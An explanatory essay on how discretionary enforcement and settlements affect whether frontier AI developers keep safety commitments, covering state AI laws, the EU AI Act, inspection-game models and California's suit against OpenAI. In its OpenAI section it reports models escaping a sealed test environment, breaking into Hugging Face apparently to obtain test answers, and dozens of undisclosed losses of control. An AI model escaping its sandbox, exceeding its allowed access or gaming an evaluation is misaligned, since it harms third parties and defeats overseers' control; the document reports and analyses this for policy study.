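# Discretionary and negotiated enforcement and whether frontier AI developers keep their safety commitments

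## Safety commitments, the laws behind them, and the incentive to keep them

Nearly every regulator and prosecutor practises discretionary enforcement, choosing which breaches of a rule to pursue and how hard to pursue them. Negotiated enforcement often follows, in which the authority and the company agree on an outcome instead of fighting the case to its end. Both are now relevant to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies have made safety commitments, which are stated promises to test, secure, report on or hold back their models. Most were voluntary at first. Since January 2026 California law has given some of them legal force, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers that break the EU's rules.

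A developer that breaks a commitment may still lose very little. An enforcer (any public body that can act on a breach, such as a state attorney general, a federal agency or the Commission) can ignore the breach, settle it for less than the maximum penalty, or drop the penalty in return for new promises. A developer's decision whether to finish an expensive round of safety tests before a release depends partly on which of these responses it expects.

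### What developers have promised

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first joint set of promises on July 21, 2023, when they affirmed eight principles at the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their systems internally and externally for a list of risks, and to tell the public what the systems can and cannot do. The wording was loose. A legal commentary from the same week, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), pointed to verbs like "developing" and "prioritizing" and noted that some of the promises described what the companies were already doing.

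The promises made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 go further. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai and the large American companies, and four more joined later. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory commits to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without mitigation, explain how it will keep risks below them, and publish both in a safety framework. If no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds, the signatory commits not to develop or deploy the model at all.

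That promise looks strong, but the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change their approach later if they explain the change publicly. The text sets no penalty for a breach, and compliance has been mixed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules, reports that one tracker of the Seoul commitments graded Anthropic B– and the other leading developers C or worse.

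A safety framework is a published document in which a developer says which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, when the model-evaluation group METR last updated its survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. All twelve describe how the company will revise the document.

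Under OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, for example, the company will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. The strength of the commitment depends largely on what "sufficiently" means, which OpenAI initially decides for itself.

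### Who can punish a breach, and with what

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, but three states have. Their laws work in roughly the same way. The developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework.

California came first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code (2025) lists four kinds of breach: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report a safety incident, and failing to comply with the developer's own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.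 Only the state attorney general can sue for it.

The last kind of breach matters most here because penalizing it turns a company's own published promise into a legal duty. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as one in which the state trusts developers, who hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk practices, and gives public bodies the means to check on them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. An awkward side effect is that a precise framework gives the attorney general more to enforce than a vague one.

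New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers the same four breaches. Section 1427 of the state's General Business Law lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, starting on January 1, 2027. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. A developer that faces a claim can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, and it can use that argument in bargaining.

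Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its caps match New York's, and the attorney general again has sole power to enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent outside party, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. An auditor could find breaches that an attorney general's office would never see. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three laws under which anyone can bring a case.

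Legislators had considered much larger penalties. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 had a maximum penalty of $10 million before it was reduced, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The same analysis notes a new exemption for misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. In New York, an amendment cut the original caps of $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. CSIS concludes more generally that the heavier proposals failed and the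 ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

The state laws may also reach few companies. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI. Another fifteen or so fell between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outsiders' estimates, and a developer knows its own figure far better than an attorney general does.

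The European Union's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and higher fines. Its heaviest duties apply to providers of models whose training compute reaches 10^25 operations, and of any smaller models that the European AI Office designates. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act includes little detail on how to do this. Most of that detail is in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which developers can voluntarily sign and follow to show that they comply. Developers that adopt neither the code nor something comparable will find compliance more complex and may face closer scrutiny, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

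Under Article 101 in the European Commission's text of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's main duties, misleads the Commission, refuses it access to a model for evaluation, or ignores a measure it has requested. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can afterwards cancel, reduce or raise the fine. In setting the amount, the Commission must also take account of commitments the company has made, either in a code of practice or directly to the Commission during a case, so a commitment can affect the size of the fine as well as the finding of a breach.

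Consumer-protection law is much older than any of these statutes, and it can cover promises that no AI law does. Under it, a company deceives people if it makes false claims to them about its conduct. *Those AI Commitments* applies this principle to the White House promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, wherever the promise appears, including in a privacy policy, in a blog post or at a public event. This applies even to promises to follow voluntary principles. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programs for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. State attorneys general have nearly identical powers.

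Loose wording protects a company less under this body of law than it might expect. The FTC looks at the "net impression" a statement leaves on a reasonable consumer, including what it implies, so a company could keep to the letter of a hedged promise and still have deceived people. This approach probably fits a pledge to publish a product's known limitations, which is addressed directly to buyers, better than a pledge about how engineers contain an experimental model inside the company. A defendant would point out that the second kind of pledge is further from anything a customer relies on.

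State attorneys general have now sued OpenAI on this theory. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging among other things that they had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General's announcement. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). California followed in November with a suit that relies on its unfair competition law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls OpenAI's safety assurances misleading. The law carries a civil penalty for each act of unfair competition, according to an earlier complaint, the California Attorney General's *People v. Hyundai*.

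The maximum penalties as of December 2026 are as follows.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general only | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general only | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general only | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027 (framework and audit duties: January 1, 2028) |
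| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2026 (fines) |
| Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | Attorney general, in the OpenAI case | $10,000 per violation, as sought from OpenAI | Already in force |

### Discretion, settlement and threats that developers believe

The statutes give enforcers a lot of discretion. New York's attorney general "may" sue, and the Commission "may" impose a fine. If California's attorney general doesn't pursue a breach of SB 53, nobody else can collect the penalty.

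Enforcement discretion is the freedom to decide whether to open a case, against whom, and what to ask for. Some of it is unavoidable, since no office has the staff to try every case. Selective enforcement means pursuing some breaches and leaving comparable ones alone. An enforcer may have a good reason, such as choosing one case that could show a whole industry what is not allowed, or a bad one, such as sparing a company with friends in government. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which.

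Once a case is open, both sides usually have reasons to end it early. A settlement ends a case by agreement, without a full trial or decision, usually for a lower or different penalty. In the EU's formal version, called a commitment decision, the authority makes the company's offered remedies binding and closes the case without a fine or a finding of infringement. The nearest equivalent in criminal law is a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges, suspend them, and drop them if the company meets set terms. Negotiability is how far a developer expects to bargain down the consequences of a breach, by any route.

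Settling is often sensible because it saves money, can fix a problem years before a court would, and may secure safety measures that no judge would have ordered. But it can also weaken deterrence for developers who have not yet decided whether to keep their commitments. A penalty deters them only if the threat is credible, meaning that the enforcer would still want to impose the penalty after a violation.

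Suppose an attorney general announces that any developer that releases a model before finishing its promised tests will face a full trial and the maximum penalty. If developers believe this, they finish their tests, and the office spends almost nothing because there are no trials. Now suppose one developer releases early anyway. A trial would take 30 units of the office's money and staff time, and a win would be worth 20 units to it. A settlement would take 5 units and bring in a smaller payment and some new testing promises, together worth 15. The office settles because that leaves it 10 units better off, while a trial would leave it 10 units worse off even if it won.

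Economists call this problem time inconsistency because the best policy to announce before a breach is not the best one to follow afterward. It can arise even when the enforcer is neither corrupt nor weak. The attorney general in the example does the right thing at each moment, and a developer that can predict this has no reason to believe the announcement. The calculation changes if the office expects to face the same few developers repeatedly, because a reputation for going to trial then has value in itself.

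### When breaking a commitment pays

One inequality, the compliance condition, captures most of what matters in the developer's decision. Breaking a commitment pays when

**G > (p_b − p_c) × S + R**

where

- G is what the developer gains from the breach, such as an earlier release or a cheaper testing program;
- p_b is the chance that it faces enforcement action if it breaks the commitment;
- p_c is the chance that it faces action even though it has kept the commitment;
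- S is the sanction it expects once the case is resolved, after any bargaining;
- R is what the breach costs it outside the case, in lost customers, departing staff and damaged reputation.

The condition comes from comparing the developer's two choices. If it breaks the commitment, it gains G, expects to lose p_b × S to enforcement, and loses R. If it keeps the commitment, it still expects to lose p_c × S, because enforcers make mistakes and careful companies have accidents that look like breaches. Breaking the commitment is the better choice exactly when the inequality holds. S deters a breach only to the extent that p_b exceeds p_c, so it gives a developer that expects to face a case whatever it does no reason to keep the commitment.

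In an invented example, a breach is worth 50 to the developer, so G = 50. The chance of action is 0.5 after a breach and 0.1 without one, the full sanction S is 100, and R is 20. The right side is (0.5 − 0.1) × 100 + 20 = 60, which is more than 50, so the developer keeps its commitment.

If the developer expects to settle for half, S falls to 50 and the right side becomes 0.4 × 50 + 20 = 40. The developer now gains by breaching, although the statute, the odds of a case and the harm to its reputation have not changed. The tipping point in this example is a sanction of 75, so the enforcer could give up a quarter of the penalty in bargaining and still deter the breach.

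Changes in the other terms can also make breach profitable. If the enforcer pursues fewer breaches and p_b drops from 0.5 to 0.35, the right side is 45 and breach is profitable even at the full sanction. If p_b stays at 0.5 but careless case selection raises p_c from 0.1 to 0.25, the right side is also 45. Raising the chance that an innocent company is pursued therefore weakens deterrence as much as lowering the chance for a guilty one by the same amount.

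The condition treats a company as a single decision-maker, but a breach may well come from a rushed team that never thought about the attorney general. In that case, G is better read as the money and time the company saves by taking less care. S also includes more than fines, since a court order to stop testing or a year of outside monitoring could easily hurt a developer more than a $1 million fine. The inequality predicts what a self-interested developer will do, but it leaves out harm to the public, and a breach that benefits the developer can be a disaster for everyone else.

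Nobody has good public figures for the value of a short lead over competitors, so this comparison of the actual penalties with what a breach might be worth is only an illustration. It assumes that a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue skips some promised tests and releases its model three weeks early. If the early release raises revenue by 5% during those three weeks and has no effect afterwards, the developer gains about $58 million in revenue. The illustration keeps the difference between the two chances of enforcement at 0.4, as in the example above.

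The expected penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is 0.4 × $1 million, or $400,000. The attorney general would have to prove about 145 separate violations, each at the maximum, before the fines alone outweighed the gain. Even for a developer right at the $500 million revenue threshold, the same assumptions give a gain of about $1.4 million, more than three times the expected penalty. New York's $3 million fine for repeat violations changes this comparison little. Under the vetoed SB 1047, a first violation on a model that cost $1 billion in computing power could have brought a fine of $100 million. The expected penalty would have been $40 million, which is at least in the same range as the gain.

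In the EU, the maximum fine for this company would be $600 million and the expected penalty $240 million, about four times the gain. The Commission could cut its fine to roughly a quarter of the maximum before a breach became profitable. That leaves comfortable room for negotiation, but it depends heavily on the guess about the value of a three-week lead. If the lead were worth ten times as much, because early customers tend to stay, the gain would be $577 million, more than the expected penalty even with the maximum fine.

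Consumer-protection law is harder to place on this scale because the penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. At $10,000 per violation, a misleading safety statement could cost a developer only $10,000 if the court counts it as one violation, or $1 billion if it counts each of 100,000 misled customers separately.

If only the state AI laws apply and a developer would be liable for just a handful of violations, nearly all the deterrence has to come from R and from whatever a court orders besides a fine. In the illustration, those would have to be worth about $57 million for the developer to keep its promise out of self-interest.

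## How enforcers choose which breaches to pursue

An enforcer's choice of cases affects both probabilities in the compliance condition. The chance of action after a breach, p_b, depends on whether anyone notices the breach and whether the enforcer then acts. If an attorney general's office learns of 60% of breaches and acts on half of those, p_b is 0.3. The chance of action against a compliant developer, p_c, rises when the enforcer mistakes an accident or a badly worded document for a breach.

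Both probabilities also depend on what each side expects of the other. An enforcer looks harder when it expects to find a breach, and a developer takes more care when it expects the enforcer to look. Economists and political scientists study this with a model called the inspection game.

### The inspection game

In the simplest version, one developer decides whether to keep a commitment while one enforcer decides whether to inspect. Neither sees the other's choice first or can bind itself in advance. As in the earlier example, a breach gains the developer 50 and the sanction is 100. This version leaves out reputation and assumes that inspections are always accurate, so p_c is zero and p_b is the chance of an inspection. An inspection lowers the enforcer's payoff by 10. An uncaught breach lowers it by 40, which represents harm to the public that an inspection would have prevented.

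In each cell below, the first number is the developer's payoff and the second is the enforcer's.

| | Enforcer inspects | Enforcer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the commitment | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |
| Developer breaks the commitment | −50, −10 | 50, −40 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the developer always keeps its commitment, the enforcer saves money by never inspecting. But if the enforcer never inspects, the developer gains by breaking the commitment. Inspection then becomes worthwhile again, which gives the developer a reason to return to keeping its commitment.

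The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options. Let p be the chance of an inspection and q the chance of a breach. The developer gets 50 − 100p on average from breaking the commitment and 0 from keeping it, so it is indifferent when p = 0.5. The enforcer loses 10 if it inspects, whatever the developer does, and 40q on average if it doesn't, so it is indifferent when q = 0.25. The enforcer therefore inspects half the time, and the developer breaks its commitment a quarter of the time.

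The general solution is

**p = G / S and q = K / V**

where K is the cost of an inspection and V is the harm that an inspection prevents when there is a breach.

Now suppose the legislature doubles the sanction to 200. The inspection rate falls to 50/200, or 0.25. The breach rate stays at 10/40, also 0.25, because the sanction does not appear in the formula for q. The larger fine deters the developer at first, but the enforcer then finds no breaches when it inspects, so it cuts back inspections until breaking the commitment is worth the risk again.

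The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about police and criminals in *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime* (1990). He objected to treating the chance of getting caught as a fixed number, like the chance of rain, when it depends on the decisions of people who respond to incentives.

The result depends on several assumptions, including the table's assumption that the enforcer cares about preventing harm and gets nothing from the fine itself. Michael Graetz, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde had already studied a different case in *The Tax Compliance Game* (1986). Their tax authority also cannot commit to an audit rate, but it wants revenue, and fines count as revenue. A higher fine makes each successful audit more valuable, so auditing remains worthwhile at a lower rate of cheating. A higher sanction also reduces breaches in the example if the enforcer values each fine it collects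 at a tenth of its amount. The breach rate is then 10/(40 + 10), or 20%, with a sanction of 100, and about 17% with a sanction of 200.

Critics also attacked the assumption that the two sides meet once and choose at the same time. William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook did so in an exchange with Tsebelis, *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (1990), and Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen's *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (1992) focused on who moves first. The order of moves matters a lot in the example. If the enforcer could publicly commit to inspecting slightly more than half the time, the developer would always comply, and the enforcer would spend about 5 on average instead of losing 10. With the sanction at 200, it would need to inspect only slightly more than a quarter of the time, at a cost of about 2.5, so a larger fine makes full compliance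 cheaper for an enforcer that can commit.

Laboratory evidence supports the critics on breaches, though not on inspections. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), Heiko Rauhut had volunteers play a version of the game for money. Inspectors inspected less when punishments were heavier, as the theory predicts, but the other players also broke the rules less often. People don't seem to adjust to each other as completely as the equilibrium requires.

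The formula also works only when the sanction is larger than the gain, and this limit matters more for AI law. If a breach is worth 50 and the sanction is 40, the developer breaks its commitment even when it is sure to be caught. Raising the sanction from 40 to 60 would cut the breach rate from 100% to 25%, but raising it from 60 to 600 would then do nothing. In the earlier illustration, skipping some tests was worth about $58 million and a single violation of SB 53 cost at most $1 million. If those guesses are roughly right, larger penalties in the state AI laws would still help, and Tsebelis's argument is a poor reason to keep them small.

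Above that range, the breach rate depends on the cost of inspection. If an inspection cost 4 instead of 10, the developer in the example would break its commitment 10% of the time instead of 25%. Outside audits like those Illinois will require could lower that cost, and so could technical staff. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

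### Why inspectors' own choices can beat random ones

In the inspection game, the enforcer knows nothing about the developer before inspecting it, but real enforcers have tips, complaints, past records and news reports. Suppose 20 companies are subject to a rule, five of them are breaking it, and the enforcer can carry out four investigations. If it picks companies at random, each has a 20% chance of being investigated. If its information leads it to investigate three companies that are in breach and one that isn't, each company in breach has a 60% chance and each of the others has about a 7% chance.

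This is the main argument for discretion. The usual argument against it is that officials will use it to spare friends, take bribes or avoid hard cases, and that a fixed schedule of inspections would prevent this. Both arguments are plausible, and economists have run a large experiment on the question.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, reports an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. The researchers randomly assigned a sample of 960 industrial plants to a treatment group or a control group. The regulator went on inspecting the control plants as it saw fit. The treatment plants got enough extra inspections to reach the officially prescribed minimum, and the regulator could not choose which of them received the extra inspections.

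The treatment roughly doubled the rate of inspection, and inspectors recorded more violations. But plants in the treatment group complied with the pollution standards only slightly more often than plants in the control group, and their average emissions did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

The most likely explanation is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. Random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than inspections the regulator chose to make, and the regulator kept its costly penalties, such as ordering a plant to close, mostly for extreme polluters. A plant found slightly over the limit usually got a letter. Plant managers could see this, so another visit gave them little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

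However, the experiment both increased the number of inspections and assigned the extra ones at random. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues built a statistical model of how the regulator chooses plants and how plants respond. They estimated that when the regulator chooses freely, it inspects half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten inspections. In the model, inspections that the regulator assigns reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure is weaker evidence than the experimental results because no group of plants received extra inspections assigned by the regulator.

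The value of discretion depends on how much inspectors know, which is a reason for caution about relying on it. Inspectors in Gujarat knew enough to make discretion valuable, but the regulator still had poor information about which plants were polluting. In the model, better monitoring would have made discretion more valuable and cut emissions further.

An attorney general watching frontier developers has a harder task. A polluting plant tends to keep polluting, and inspectors may be able to find it from visible smoke, neighbours' complaints and past readings. A developer that skips a safety test leaves much less for an outsider to notice. But there are so few frontier developers that an office with enough technical staff could inspect all of them every year, and then choosing whom to sue would matter more than choosing whom to inspect.

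### California and OpenAI

California has the longest public record of enforcement decisions about a frontier developer, beginning with a negotiation over OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit company. Attorney General Rob Bonta was one of the officials who cleared the restructuring in October 2025. He signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report. The state therefore had commitments from OpenAI before SB 53 took effect.

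The first public allegation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026, and Altman said it was the company's first to reach the "High" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards at that level against the model deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had apparently released the model without those safeguards.

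*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI based its defence on the wording of its own framework, which it called "ambiguous". The company said the framework required the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

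This is close to an ideal test of whether a company's published framework binds it, because nobody had been hurt, the dispute was about a promise, and the evidence was mostly public. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There are good reasons for that policy, but other developers can't tell whether the office examined the complaint and rejected it, is still working on it, or never looked at it. The state sued OpenAI nine months later over a different matter.

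In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models were supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment, but they found a flaw in a service that fetched outside software and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

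SB 53 was a poor fit for the incident because its duty to report critical safety incidents covers a short list of harms, such as death and injury, and excludes events during a safety evaluation. According to Mission Local, an official from the state's emergency services office said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that later that month OpenAI called on the state to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier.

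A coalition of 15 other states demanded an explanation from OpenAI in August, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. His office was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

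The lawsuit followed on November 16, less than seven weeks after the subpoena. Its caption cites two legal grounds, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. SB 53 does not appear in the caption or the opening allegations. A breach of SB 53 could support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws, but the case as framed is based on deception and danger to the public.

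In the deception claim, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it was missing or ignoring signs that agents had already escaped. The Attorney General also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That sounds much like the SB 53 offence of not following one's own framework, although an internal policy need not be part of the published framework. Unlike the deception claim, a nuisance claim doesn't require a promise, so a developer that had said nothing about safety could still face one if its testing endangered the public.

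In its complaint, California also criticizes OpenAI's conduct during the investigation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of messages. No court has yet tested these allegations.

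California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger they create. It is also seeking restitution, any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, or $500 million if it counted one for each of 100,000 misled users. An order governing how OpenAI tests its models could easily matter more to the company than a $400,000 penalty.

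OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem all the leading labs have recognised (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

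This complaint of selective enforcement has some merit. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed unauthorised activity by their agents in 2026. Four days before the state sued, a group of nonprofits brought their own case under the Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including a false report to Philadelphia police, which it attributes to an Anthropic model. The nonprofits seek only court orders, but their suit shows that private groups can at least try to challenge conduct for which SB 53 gives them no claim.

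The state can answer that OpenAI's case was the worst one available. It had an identifiable victim, hundreds of coordinated agents, dozens of undisclosed incidents and, on the state's account, an uncooperative defendant. An office with the resources for only one large case would sensibly start there, much as Gujarat's inspectors went to the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Pointing to other offenders is also a weak defence on the merits, since it does not show that OpenAI's own assurances were true.

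### The other state suits

Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI when California filed, but those suits were over harm to people who use ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to kill themselves or others. Florida's Attorney General presents the state's case as the first such suit by a state. Its ten counts include negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land.

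These suits raise the expected cost of selling an unsafe product. A developer can learn much less from them about what happens if it skips a test or ignores a threshold in its safety framework and no user is harmed.

### What other developers can learn from one case

A rival deciding whether to keep its own commitments would want to know how active California's office is likely to be. To use invented numbers, suppose the rival at first thinks the office is equally likely to be active, suing over 60% of serious public incidents, or passive, suing over 10%. If the rival considers only the OpenAI incident and the suit that followed, it should raise its estimate that the office is active from 50% to 86%.

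But the rival also knows about the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, which the state's suit does not name. If it treats those incidents as comparable, it has seen one incident lead to a suit and two that did not. An active office would produce that pattern with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.096, and a passive office with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.081. The rival's estimate that the office is active then rises only to 54%. The rival may well decide that the incidents were not comparable or that more suits are coming, and the office's statement about monitoring the industry suggests more suits. Still, the suit is weaker evidence of an active office than it seems on its own.

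The case says even less about breaches that cause no public incident. Suppose that skipping promised tests raises the chance of a serious public incident from 2% to 5%, and that the state sues after 60% of such incidents. When there is no incident, suppose it discovers and pursues only 2% of breaches and never sues a compliant developer. Then

p_b = 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.049

p_c = 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012

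The difference is about 0.037, less than a tenth of the 0.4 in the earlier examples. With a sanction of 100, the threat of enforcement reduces a gain of 50 by only 3.7. An enforcer that waits for incidents is partly punishing bad luck, because careful developers sometimes have incidents and careless ones usually don't.

Suing after every incident, rather than after 60% of them, would raise the difference only to about 0.05, while pursuing 20% of the quiet breaches would raise it to about 0.21. A quiet breach resembles the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which involved a document, a release date and an argument about what a sentence means. Other companies would learn more about the value of their written commitments from a public ruling on one such dispute, even one in the developer's favour, than from another suit over a hack. Such a case would also cost the attorney general's office less than a second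 one on the scale of Hugging Face.

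## How an expected settlement lowers the penalty for a breach

Bargaining affects the compliance condition through S, the expected sanction, which falls when a developer expects to settle for less than the full penalty. Even an enforcer that can dictate settlement terms may collect less from guilty companies than it would if it never settled, because settling with some of them makes it less worthwhile to investigate the rest.

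### The case for settling

The obvious reason to settle is cost. Guilty pleas, the criminal courts' version of settlement, may account for 90% to 95% of convictions in the United States, according to *Guilt and Guilty Pleas*. No prosecutor's office could afford to try all of those cases.

Settlement offers can also sort the guilty from the innocent. A company usually knows whether it broke its commitment, but the enforcer has to find out. If the enforcer offers every suspect a somewhat reduced penalty, guilty companies that expect to lose will accept it and innocent ones that expect to win will refuse. Gene Grossman and Michael Katz made this argument in *Plea Bargaining and Social Welfare* (1983).

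David Friedman's *In Defense of Plea Bargaining* gives a simplified numerical example. A prosecutor has charged 100 defendants and knows that 90 are guilty, but not which ones. Trials always reach the correct verdict, and the penalty after a conviction is 100. The prosecutor offers each defendant a penalty of 90 for a guilty plea. All 90 guilty defendants accept, and the ten innocent ones go to trial and are acquitted. The guilty receive nearly the full penalty, at a tenth of the cost of trying everyone.

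The sorting works only if the prosecutor will keep spending money to try the last ten defendants, who are probably innocent. Once every guilty defendant has pleaded guilty, the prosecutor knows that the remaining ten are innocent and has no reason to try them. A guilty defendant who foresees this will also refuse the offer and wait for the prosecutor to drop the case.

### Franzoni's model

The economist Luigi Franzoni built a model around this problem. Franzoni (1995), in *Prosecutorial discretion and criminal deterrence*, set out the details in a working paper, and the published version is Franzoni's *Negotiated Enforcement and Credible Deterrence* (1999). Events happen in this order:

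1. The legislature sets the penalty, F.
2. A company decides whether to comply. Some companies always comply on principle, and the others comply only if they expect a breach to cost more than it gains them.
3. Chance determines whether the enforcer takes up the company's case.
4. The enforcer makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer to close the case for a payment of q.
5. The company accepts or refuses.
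6. If the company refuses, the enforcer decides how hard to investigate.

The enforcer's effort determines a, the chance that it can prove a guilty company's breach. The investigation costs ½ca², so each further increase in a costs more than the last. The enforcer can never convict an innocent company, so innocent companies refuse every settlement offer. By this stage the breach has either happened or not, and the enforcer wants to maximize what it collects minus its own costs.

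The solution starts from the last step. Let g be the enforcer's estimate, after a refusal, of the chance that the company is guilty. An investigation then brings in g × a × F on average and costs ½ca², so the best level of effort is a = gF/c, if that is at most 1.

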